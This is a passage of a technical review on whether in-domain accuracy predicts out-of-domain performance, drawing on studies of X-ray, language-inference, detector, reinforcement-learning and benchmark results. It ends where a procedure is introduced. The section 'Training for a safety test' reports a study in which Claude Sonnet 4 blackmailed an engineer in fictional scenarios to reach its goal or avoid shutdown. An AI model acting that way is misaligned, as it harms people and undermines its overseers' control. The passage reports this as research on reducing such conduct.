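The team chose the X-rays by looking at models' answers to them, then measured other models on the same X-rays, so the examples were not held out. This shows that those particular X-rays give consistent results across models, but it does not give a developer a rule for recognising such X-rays at the next hospital, where there may be no labels. The selected subsets overlapped from one size to the next more than random ones would, but some overlap is expected because each selection used the same table of answers.

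Patient records partly address this problem. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest. The selected X-rays also differed from the full set in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. But some of the differences are small, such as one category of pleural condition that made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. A group can be slightly over-represented in a subset without showing a falling trend itself. The algorithm tended to pick camera-trap photographs of bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, and to leave out daylight photographs with the bobcat in the centre of the frame. Automatic descriptions of the subsets, such as "x-ray or radiographic" for everyday objects, were unreliable.

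### How much of the data is affected?

The size of a negative subset can overstate the number of examples on which better models do worse. The algorithm must fill the subset with a fixed number of examples, so it can add some on which better models do better, as long as the others outweigh them. Suppose that for each additional point of ID accuracy, accuracy falls by one point on 30% of a test set and rises by half a point on another 47%. The combined slope on this 77% of the test set is slightly negative, although better models do better on most of these examples. The X-ray results are consistent with such dilution, since the correlation weakens quickly as the subset grows from 40,000 to 60,000 examples.

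Even a correlation of −0.97 doesn't show how much out-of-domain accuracy falls as in-domain accuracy rises, because the line may be nearly flat. Slopes would show this, but the team's main results are correlations.

For both reasons, some accounts of the work go further than the evidence. Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT article, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A negative correlation means that models with better ID scores tend to score worse on the subset, but the top model can still be far from the worst there. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of combining different kinds of example, and softened this to "can be" in the published abstract.

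The overall trend is also valid. It correctly ranks models by average accuracy on the full mix of examples, which is what a developer needs if new data will have the same mix and all mistakes matter equally. The subset matters when the mix may change, or when failures on one group of patients would be unacceptable even if average accuracy were high.

Even on the selected examples, the sign of the correlation depends on which models are tested. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that handle both images and text and had not been trained on the ID data for the task. On the subsets that gave negative correlations for the trained networks, these models gave positive correlations of at least +0.62 in all five image datasets. They warn against taking this as proof of robustness. The ID and OOD images were both out of domain for these models, or both in domain if the pretraining data included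 the public datasets. Either way, the "ID" score did not measure how well a model had fitted one domain at the expense of another.

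## Does the relation hold for language models?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned their task from one known dataset, so it was clear which tests came from the same source. General language models learn from vast collections of text, whose contents developers often keep secret. Even when the text is public, as it is for the OLMo2 models, checking whether it includes a given test is hard. For these models, "in domain" therefore has a clear meaning only relative to something narrower, such as a dataset used for fine-tuning or a benchmark that developers optimised for.

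### One task, eight datasets

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models from three families (OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM) on natural language inference. They trained each model on at most 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, then tested it on the other collection and six further datasets. Three of these six, HANS, ANLI and PAWS, contain examples designed to make shortcuts fail. Every label was yes or no, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

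The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs. In each run, the team used the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy.

| Model | SNLI (ID) | MNLI | SciTail | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 94.2 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 94.3 | 78.2 | 68.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| OPT 13B | 95.3 | 82.0 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 48.6 |
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 49.7 |
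| OLMo2 7B | 90.6 | 70.7 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 64.6 |
| OLMo2 13B | 80.4 | 61.4 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
| SmolLM 3B | 97.3 | 90.5 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 76.3 |

The largest OPT model scored 96.1% in domain and 86.0% on MNLI, but did no better than guessing on PAWS. A researcher who tested it only on MNLI would have concluded that it generalises well.

Across the eight models, the Spearman correlation between ID and OOD scores depends on the OOD dataset. It is 0.90 for MNLI, 0.50 for HANS, 0.33 for SciTail and 0.24 for PAWS. With only eight models, the true correlations for the last three could easily be zero.

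Choosing between model families by ID accuracy can go badly wrong. When the models were trained on MNLI instead, SmolLM had the highest ID accuracy (93.7%) but the lowest accuracy (52.6%) on SciTail, a set of science questions. The largest OPT model scored 89.0% in domain and 74.7% on SciTail. The 22-point difference between the two models on SciTail is far larger than the variation between runs, which was three to four points for both. Within the OPT family, however, the four sizes ranked in the same order on MNLI and SciTail.

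### Partial correlation

Boglioni and colleagues mainly tested whether a model that does well on one OOD dataset also does well on another. Scores on two OOD datasets may correlate simply because both rise with ID accuracy during training. They therefore used partial correlation, which removes the part of each score that ID accuracy explains.

They measured all the scores at many checkpoints during fine-tuning. For each OOD dataset, they fitted a smooth curve that predicts the OOD score from the ID score. A checkpoint's effective robustness on that dataset is its actual OOD score minus the predicted score. The partial correlation is the Pearson correlation between the checkpoints' effective robustness on two OOD datasets.

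If the fitted curves are straight lines, there is a formula for it. Let *r*₁₂ be the simple correlation between the two OOD scores, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be their correlations with the ID score. Then

$$r_{12\cdot\text{ID}} = \frac{r_{12}-r_1r_2}{\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}}.$$

If both OOD scores have a correlation of 0.9 with ID accuracy and 0.85 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for ID accuracy is 0.21. If their correlation with each other is 0.75, which still looks strong, the partial correlation is −0.32. Checkpoints that score higher on one dataset than their ID accuracy predicts then tend to score lower than predicted on the other.

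The next table gives some of the partial correlations for models trained on MNLI. WNLI tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, and RTE is a general set of inference problems.

| Model | SNLI and WNLI | RTE and PAWS | HANS and ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| OPT 6.7B | −0.54 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| OPT 13B | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| OPT 30B | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
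| OLMo2 7B | 0.93 | −0.99 | 0.72 |
| OLMo2 13B | −0.06 | −0.93 | 0.78 |
| OLMo2 32B | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that no clear trend holds across models, and that even the sign of the correlation for a given pair of datasets depends on the model and the training data. That is slightly too strong for HANS and ANLI, where the partial correlation was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and training set and −0.02 in the other. For other pairs, the sign did change with the training set. SmolLM had positive partial correlations for all 21 pairs of OOD datasets after training on MNLI, but negative ones for nine of them after training on SNLI.

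A negative partial correlation is not a negative relation between ID and OOD accuracy, because the method removes that relation before it compares the OOD scores. The removed part was substantial. The fitted curves explained 62% of the variation in OOD scores on average, and straight lines explained 45%. (These figures do not show whether OOD scores rose or fell with ID scores.)

The most extreme correlations may be coincidental, because neighbouring checkpoints in a run are alike and two quantities that drift slowly during training can have a correlation near 1 or −1 by chance. OLMo2's −0.99 could be an example, since its scores changed smoothly. Boglioni and colleagues wrote in the 2025 preprint that the choice of curve had only a minor effect, but in the final version they wrote that it matters. The experiments also cover only one task, very small training sets and models of up to about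 32 billion parameters. The team could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test data during pretraining.

### What fine-tuning adds to a detector

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) examines the internals of language models fine-tuned to tell AI text from human text, to see which part of their skill carries over to new data. The OOD test used text from AI systems that had supplied no training examples. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a random AI passage gets a higher score than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5.

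Smirnov split each detector's internal signal into a part inherited from the original model and a part added by fine-tuning. The inherited part lies along a direction that roughly orders passages by how predictable their wording is. On text from new AI systems, the inherited part alone scored 0.72 to 0.86, and the added part only 0.55 to 0.60. A simple classifier trained on the original model's features scored 0.752, compared with 0.831 for the fine-tuned detector, so it achieved 76% of the detector's improvement over guessing.

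Another test compared AI and human passages that were equally typical by the detector's internal measure. Detection of text from new AI systems fell from 0.85 to 0.58, but in-domain detection stayed at 0.99. The detector had therefore learned cues other than typicality that work very well in domain and hardly at all elsewhere.

These cues did not make the detectors worse out of domain. When Smirnov trained both kinds of classifier on the same data, full fine-tuning still did better on new AI systems for four of five model architectures. Fine-tuning helped a lot in domain and a little outside it, which fits a line that rises slowly better than one that falls.

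But the inherited signal fails under a different shift, because polished human prose is also predictable. One detector gave the median formal essay by a native English writer a 99.5% probability of being AI-written. At the threshold where it caught 90% of the text from new AI systems, it also flagged 69% of formal human writing from other sources. The same feature helps on one OOD test and hurts on another, so two OOD scores can move in opposite directions.

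Smirnov reports the same conflict across 56 deployed detectors, with a Spearman correlation of −0.85 between detecting text from new AI systems and not falsely flagging formal writers. But the analysis left out 20 detectors that were weak at both. Excluding them makes the correlation more negative even if the two abilities are unrelated, so the figure probably overstates the conflict.

### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

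Developers of reasoning models face a similar selection problem between two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then attempts problems, and training rewards answers that a program can verify. Developers often choose the model with the best score after SFT for the RL stage. Like selecting a model by its in-domain score, this assumes that the best model now will also be best under later conditions, although it doesn't test distribution shift because the benchmarks may be the same before and after RL.

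Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether accuracy after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) predicts accuracy after reinforcement learning (RL) on seven mathematics benchmarks. For one Llama model with eight billion parameters, accuracy after SFT explained 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL. Training for eight passes over the same SFT examples, rather than two, gave higher accuracy after SFT but lower accuracy after RL. Training only on short solutions also improved accuracy after SFT quickly, but led to lower accuracy after RL than training on a random selection.

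The team found two better predictors, the loss on held-out SFT examples and Pass@64 (the share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts). The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure's predicted result and the actual result after RL.

| What varied during SFT | Model | Accuracy after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
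| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3 8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

An invented example shows why Pass@64 helps. Model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 50% with either one attempt or 64. Model B has a 40% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so it scores 40% with one attempt and almost 100% with 64. The type of RL that Kang and colleagues used can learn from a problem only if at least one attempt succeeds. It therefore cannot improve A on the problems A never solves, but it can improve B on every problem, even though A has the higher accuracy with one attempt.

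The held-out loss is an in-domain measure because the held-out examples come from the same source as the SFT data. As the number of passes grew, this loss eventually rose sharply while benchmark accuracy was still improving, so the in-domain data contained a warning that accuracy did not show. However, the loss can't be used to compare models trained on different SFT datasets, because each dataset has its own held-out examples.

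Accuracy after SFT was still a useful guide to accuracy after RL in these experiments, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8. It was least useful for the third model, Qwen3 with four billion parameters. With more passes of SFT, this model's accuracy before RL was well above the original model's, but its accuracy after RL fell.

Long SFT doesn't always hurt performance after RL. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) ran RL from four SFT checkpoints, between 1,000 and 4,000 steps. Scores before RL improved only moderately across checkpoints, but scores after RL jumped at about 2,000 steps and peaked at about 3,000. The model still responded well to RL when it fitted the SFT data very closely. Four checkpoints are too few to locate the peak precisely, and the difference from Kang and colleagues' results suggests that the best stopping point depends on the task and the data.

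### Training for a safety test

Developers also test how models behave, and they can train a model on cases that resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4. The test puts the model in fictional situations where an unethical act, such as blackmailing an engineer, would help it reach its goal or avoid being shut down. Before the extra training, the model committed such an act in 22% of cases.

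The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and trained the model on responses that avoided the unethical act, but the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data. But the model showed no such improvement on a separate set of automated audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct.

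The researchers then trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens (pieces of text) of this data reduced the rate as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases did, and the resulting model did better on the audit. As with the 100 BERT models, models with nearly equal scores on one test performed differently on another.

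The two datasets differed in more than their similarity to the test. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this rewriting, the rate of unethical actions was 19%, so the quality of the responses mattered a great deal. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a near-perfect test score can be misleading, but weaker evidence that dissimilar training data is better in itself.

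In the same work, the team also trained a series of models on different amounts and mixtures of documents about Anthropic's statement, and here scores did rise together. Models that recalled the statement better also gave better answers to open questions about their values and resorted to blackmail less often, although the documents did not target the blackmail test. The test score was much more informative when the training had a broad aim than when it copied the test.

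### Strong correlations between benchmarks

The relation appears much more consistent in comparisons of many general models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations with results for all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.79. The benchmarks ranged from academic knowledge and scientific coding to paid professional work. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, and the 96 configurations came from 89 distinct models.

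*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, filling 23% of the table of models and benchmarks. In the parts of the table with no gaps, two underlying numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation in scores. The first reflects general capability. The second separates types of task, with long documents and some coding tests at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other.

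These patterns are strong enough to predict scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of each of 27 models using only five of its own scores and data from models released earlier. The typical error was 4.83 points, counting the five known scores as errors of zero. In a separate test with half of each model's scores hidden, the predictions put two models in the right order 92% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart, and 84% of the time across all pairs, including near-ties.

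Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against reading too much into individual correlations. Scores on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, and WideSearch, a test of web search, have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had scores on both. All five were frontier models, and the strongest overall tended to lead on both tests. They attribute the high correlation to the choice of models rather than to any special link between the two skills.

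Searching many benchmarks for the best match makes such figures more likely. Two unrelated benchmarks compared on five models will have a correlation above 0.9 or below -0.9 about 4% of the time. Someone who compares one benchmark with 100 unrelated others on five models will almost certainly find at least one correlation that strong. This does not undermine Zhu's average, which covers every pair of benchmarks and uses 96 configurations.

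### Why both can be true

The leaderboards compare models that differ in almost everything, including size, training data and age. Boglioni and colleagues compared checkpoints of one model and then removed the variation explained by its ID score. A simple calculation shows how much these differences in method can matter.

Suppose general ability explains 79% of the variation on every benchmark, and the other 21% is specific to each one. Every pair of benchmarks then has a correlation of 0.79, but the correlation is zero among models with the same general ability. If some of the specific skills are related, a few pairs will be positively correlated among those models and others negatively, even though every pair has a strong positive correlation across the whole leaderboard.

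Most developers are somewhere in between, because the models they compare have a restricted range of general ability. If the standard deviation of that ability is only a fifth of what it is on the leaderboard, its variance shrinks by a factor of 25, and the correlation falls to 0.0316/(0.0316 + 0.21), or about 0.13.

Differences in the models' ages help explain the strong correlations on the leaderboard. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor, and advises buyers to compare models released around the same time. In the calculation above, removing half of the variation in general ability would lower the correlation only from 0.79 to 0.65. Models of the same age can therefore still differ enough in general ability for one benchmark to predict another. But the correlation depends on which models are compared. In BenchScope's subset of 188 models,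 scores for mathematics and for reasoning about stories were negatively related.

These leaderboard correlations don't predict what happens when a developer trains a model for one benchmark, because they come mostly from differences in general ability, which tend to affect every score. Training on close copies of a test can raise the part of the score specific to that test and leave the rest unchanged, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.

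## Should in-domain accuracy be used to choose a robust model?

A developer who has to ship one model needs to know how much OOD accuracy a wrong choice would lose, and a correlation across many models does not give that figure. The selection cost does. It is the OOD accuracy of the best candidate minus that of the candidate a selection rule picks:

$$\text{cost} = \max_{m}\,\text{OOD}(m) - \text{OOD}(m_{\text{chosen}}).$$

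Two invented sets of five models show how far the cost and the correlation can diverge.

| | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Pearson's *r* | Cost of ID selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 60, 70, 80, 90, 92 | 40, 50, 60, 75, 65 | 0.95 | 10 points |
| Set B | 90, 90.5, 91, 91.5, 92 | 70.5, 70.2, 70.8, 70.0, 70.4 | −0.21 | 0.4 points |

In set A, ID accuracy predicts out-of-domain accuracy very well overall, but the model with the highest ID accuracy does ten points worse out of domain than the runner-up. In set B, ID accuracy doesn't predict out-of-domain accuracy at all, but choosing by it loses almost nothing because the five models are about equally good out of domain. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show how much out-of-domain accuracy a developer would lose by choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy.

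*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) applies the same idea, under the name "normalized regret", to rules for finding the model whose performance drops least between domains. The best kind of rule differed across the benchmark's three network architectures.

The OOD accuracy lost by selecting on ID accuracy depends on the list of candidates. The loss is zero whenever no candidate beats the chosen model OOD, even if all of them are poor. Noise can also inflate the measured loss, because the best OOD score is partly luck. If ten equally good models each have an OOD score with a standard error of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and ID selection will appear to lose accuracy when it loses none.

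### Three decisions

Developers use in-domain accuracy to compare very different models, to choose among near-equal finalists and to decide when to stop training. It is a much better guide for the first use than for the other two.

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) took ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, and tested them on SQuAD and five other collections. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one.

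| Model | SQuAD (ID) | TriviaQA | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | SearchQA | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, large | 89.25 | 47.90 | 37.90 | 46.85 | 35.85 | 62.18 |
| DeBERTa, large | 89.25 | 47.98 | 41.93 | 45.20 | 19.05 | 54.24 |
| RoBERTa, large | 87.87 | 45.22 | 33.80 | 46.90 | 19.05 | 58.36 |
| T5, large | 86.11 | 46.43 | 37.93 | 47.45 | 21.35 | 67.83 |
| BERT, base | 81.00 | 37.32 | 20.67 | 38.15 | 19.35 | 45.88 |

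BERT has the lowest in-domain score of the ten models and also came last on three of the five other collections, so rejecting it on its in-domain score was safe. But ELECTRA and DeBERTa tie for the highest in-domain score, and they perform differently elsewhere. DeBERTa beats ELECTRA by 4 points on AdversarialQA and trails it by almost 17 on SearchQA. On NaturalQuestions, T5 beats both, so a developer who selects a model by in-domain accuracy loses 5.7 or 13.6 points, depending on how they break the tie.

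Comparing very different models by in-domain accuracy can still fail if they were trained in different ways. Of the two animal classifiers trained on Serengeti data, the one that scored higher in Africa scored 21 points lower than the other in America.

The decision about when to stop training is the riskiest of the three, because the candidates are versions of one model that differ mainly in how closely they fit the training domain. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) compared ID and OOD validation on eight prediction tasks that use tables of records. They used each kind of validation data both to tune the models and to decide when to stop training. The choice usually made little difference to OOD performance with small training sets, but it began to matter from about a million examples. When they selected neural networks by ID validation, more training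 data kept improving ID performance but worsened OOD performance on the weather, flight-delay and cooking-time tasks. When they used OOD validation instead, OOD performance generally improved or levelled off as training data increased. Tree-based models suffered less from ID validation.

Selecting on ID validation also led to larger networks, especially when the training set was larger. Out of domain, networks with about 100,000 parameters did as well as any on most tasks. Developers with a lot of data therefore have more reason to distrust ID selection, even though their ID scores are more precise.

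### The three rules in DomainBed

In the DomainBed experiments, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain of each dataset for testing and trained models on the rest with 20 random combinations of settings. They set aside 20% of each domain for choosing among these models, which they did in three ways.

- Training-domain validation pools the held-back examples from the training domains and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This is ID selection.
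- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a model without one of the training domains, tests it on that domain, and repeats this for each training domain in turn. The settings with the best average win, and a new model trains with them on all the training domains.
- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection, picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back examples from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject oracle selection as a valid way to run a benchmark, since the test domain is supposed to be unseen. They included it for reference and tested only the final version of each model, once, on the test domain, so it could not be used to choose when to stop training. The table gives the OOD accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) under each selection rule, averaged over the choice of test domain.

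| Dataset | Training domains | Left-out domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| Average | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

ID selection came within two points of the oracle on average. It also beat selection on a left-out domain, even though a left-out domain resembles the real problem more closely. Most of the gap between these two methods comes from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training. Without Colored MNIST, the averages are 69.5% for ID selection, 68.7% for selection on a left-out domain and 70.7% for the oracle.

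Under every selection rule, none of the eight specialised methods beat the average of ordinary training by more than one point. But an average can hide a method that works on one problem. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% under ID selection and 70.2% under oracle selection. The search had produced networks that largely ignored colour, but accuracy was 18 points lower under ID selection because it did not choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that anyone who proposes such a method should also specify that rule.

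### For and against ID selection

There are strong practical reasons to use ID selection. ID selection needs no data from the new domain and cannot leak information about the test set. ID examples are also usually plentiful, so the scores have small errors. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, notes that most studies in its field validate on the training domains, and describes oracle selection as unattainable in real use.

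ID selection also lost little accuracy in other measurements. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* compared it with oracle selection on two large image collections, DomainNet and NICO++, each split in two ways. With one test domain at a time, oracle selection scored between 0.07 and 1.26 points higher. The paper treats this gap as a measure of leakage from the test data, but it is also the accuracy a developer gives up by using ID selection.

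Teney and colleagues object that selecting models by ID accuracy hides evidence against the practice. Researchers who assume that ID and OOD accuracy rise together discard every model with less than the best ID accuracy, so they never learn whether some of those models had higher OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues also reject the advice to concentrate on ID accuracy, because where OOD accuracy rises and then falls as ID accuracy increases, a developer has to increase ID accuracy up to a point and then give some of it up to improve OOD accuracy further. They recommend tracking several measures, such as performance on several distributions.

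The objection is logically correct, but it does not show that ID selection usually sacrifices much OOD accuracy. In DomainBed, oracle selection could pick models that ID selection had passed over, yet it gained more than 1.5 points on only one of the five natural-image datasets, Terra Incognita. This is fair evidence that ID selection lost little among those candidates, but weaker evidence about candidates nobody trained. Oracle selection was limited to 20 settings within ranges the researchers had picked beforehand, and to the last checkpoint of each run, so it could not pick a robust model from early in training. Many of these benchmarks may also lack harmful shifts in spurious features, which would make ID selection look safer than it is.

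### The danger of a single OOD set

Labelled data from a single other domain can be a worse guide for choosing a robust model than ID data. In one case in Ye and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST, the settings with the best accuracy in a nearby domain did worse than guessing in the worst domain. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports a similar problem with models that must recognise new combinations of familiar attributes. Selecting on one combination held out of training usually worked worse than ID selection, even though ID selection averaged 9.26% below the oracle. The researchers also worried that pure OOD selection would favour underfitted models, which do well on the held-out combination and poorly on familiar ones.

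Repeated tuning on a single OOD set fits the model to that set's peculiarities, just as repeated tuning on one ID test set can.

### Several shifted sets

Using several sets reduces this danger. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with various robustness techniques and tested them on pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, sorted into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects). For each group, they chose a technique and its settings using clean pictures, the other three groups, or held-out pictures from the same group. The chosen models had average errors of 24.4%, 16.7% and 14.0%, respectively. Compared with selecting on the same group, selecting on clean pictures therefore raised the error by 10.4 points, while selecting on the other groups raised it by only 2.7 without using the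 corruptions in the final test. Artificial corruptions probably have more in common than hospitals or countries do, so the benefit may be smaller for natural shifts.

The same team trained reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, on judgments of helpfulness and tested them on judgments of harmlessness. ID selection led to an error of 48.0%, barely better than guessing. Selecting on half of the harmlessness data reduced the error on the other half to 38.6%. Adding random noise to the inputs, with the amount tuned only on helpfulness data, gave nearly the same error, 38.8%. ID validation had therefore found good settings for this technique, and nearly all the extra error from ID selection came from choosing a different one.

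Developers who have dated records can use the most recent ones as a shifted validation set. For flight delays, Rubachev and colleagues trained on data from 2016–2022, validated on 2023 and tested on 2024. In a further experiment with stronger shifts, validation sets of 5,000 to 40,000 examples worked about equally well for selecting neural networks. This approach relies on next year differing from the training years in roughly the same way as this year does.

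### Worst-group accuracy

When the expected danger is a known spurious feature, developers can sort the ID examples into groups, such as cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and select by accuracy in the worst group. If group *g* makes up a share *w_g* of the new data and the model's accuracy on it is *a_g*, then

$$\text{OOD} = \sum_g w_g\,a_g \;\ge\; \min_g a_g.$$

Overall accuracy cannot fall below accuracy on the worst group, whatever the new mix of groups. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2025) uses worst-group error because it does not depend on which test distribution the model will be used on.

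The guarantee fails if the pictures within a group change, or if a new group appears, such as cows on snow. It also requires someone to identify the spurious feature and label it. The groups that matter most are often small. With 180 examples and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 3 points, so differences between the top models can easily be due to chance.

Jiang and Teney try to choose a training method without trial and error. They trained a program on many datasets with known shifts to predict which of five methods will suit a dataset, based on properties such as its size and imbalances. The program's choices gave lower worst-group error on unseen datasets than always using any one method. They expect it to work only for shifts related to those it was trained on, and its main version also needs labels for the spurious feature.

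### Estimates from unlabelled data

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled data from the new domain, which they can use to measure how often models agree. Two models agree on an image when they give it the same label, right or wrong, so measuring agreement needs no correct labels. Baek and colleagues found that when networks' in-domain and out-of-domain accuracies lie on a line on the probit scale, the agreement rates of pairs of networks lie on nearly the same line. Developers can therefore estimate the accuracy line from agreement rates.

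1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees in domain and outside.
2. Fit a straight line to these rates on the probit scale.
3. Use that line to convert each network's ID accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

For example, if the line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2 on the probit scale, a network with 90% ID accuracy has an estimated OOD accuracy of about 80%. When the slope is positive, this basic version ranks the networks exactly as ID accuracy does, so it can predict a large drop in accuracy but cannot correct a bad choice of network. A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others on OOD data, which can change the ranking.

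Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods for predicting OOD performance without labels, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. They measured the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual performance and counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. The methods include the agreement method and average thresholded confidence (ATC), which learns a confidence threshold on ID data and predicts accuracy as the share of new examples whose confidence is above that threshold.

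| OOD dataset | Agreement | ATC | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, artificial corruptions | 0.99 | 0.95 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C, artificial corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2, remade test set | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | −0.64 | 0.30 | 2 |
| CelebA, worst group of faces | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0 |
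| CheXpert, worst group of chest X-rays | −0.53 | 0.05 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that most current methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. The averages support this, but there are exceptions. Nine methods were effective on the natural photographs of NICO++, and only four on the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C. Spurious features explain the worst failures better than the distinction between synthetic and natural shifts does. In CelebA, for example, blond hair is correlated with being female in the training pictures, and networks confidently misclassify blond men. When Yu and colleagues divided another dataset by class, with no strong spurious correlation involved, the average correlation across five of the methods was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every class.

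So the estimates are least reliable where a developer most needs an alternative to ID accuracy. They may also add little where they work best, such as on ImageNet-V2, where ID accuracy already predicts OOD accuracy almost perfectly. The ten methods do not include ranking by ID accuracy, which is the baseline they would have to beat. *ODP-Bench* also reports in an appendix that the agreement method can rank models well even when their confidence no longer matches their accuracy, so a developer cannot use that match to decide when to trust the ranking.

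### Do OOD tests reveal shortcuts?

A shifted test set helps only if models that rely on spurious features lose accuracy on it. Štefánik and colleagues checked this for question answering, using five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they split the SQuAD validation questions into those it can solve and those it cannot, and measured how much accuracy a model lost on the second group. They then ranked ten models by average reliance on shortcuts and compared this ranking with the models' ranking on each test, using Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models appear in the same order in both rankings.

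The correlation was 0.70 for the ordinary ID test. It was somewhat higher for three of the OOD collections: 0.75 for NewsQA, 0.76 for AdversarialQA, and 0.81 or 0.87 for TriviaQA (the paper gives both figures). It was far lower for the other two, at 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. T5 scored highest on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but it lost an average of 4.65% of its accuracy when shortcuts did not work, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA and 4.07% for DeBERTa, the two models with the best ID scores.

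One reason in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy can rise together is that the datasets contain the same shortcuts, so a model that relies on them can score higher on both. A model trained on SearchQA lost 16.21% of its accuracy when SQuAD's shortcuts did not work, about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself.

The differences among the better tests are too small to rank them. Ten models make 45 pairs, so correlations of 0.70 and 0.75 differ by the ordering of about one pair. The ID test also has an advantage, because the researchers used the same SQuAD questions to measure reliance on shortcuts. No test predicted reliance on the most damaging shortcut well. That shortcut, a preference for answers of a certain length, reduced every model's accuracy by more than 10%, but its correlation with the test rankings never exceeded 0.29. The study is good evidence that an OOD test can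 be a poor check for shortcuts, but weaker evidence that ID tests are a good one.

### A procedure

In-domain accuracy is useful for ruling out weak models, but the choice among the remaining models should be based on other evidence. A developer with some labelled data from other domains could proceed as follows.

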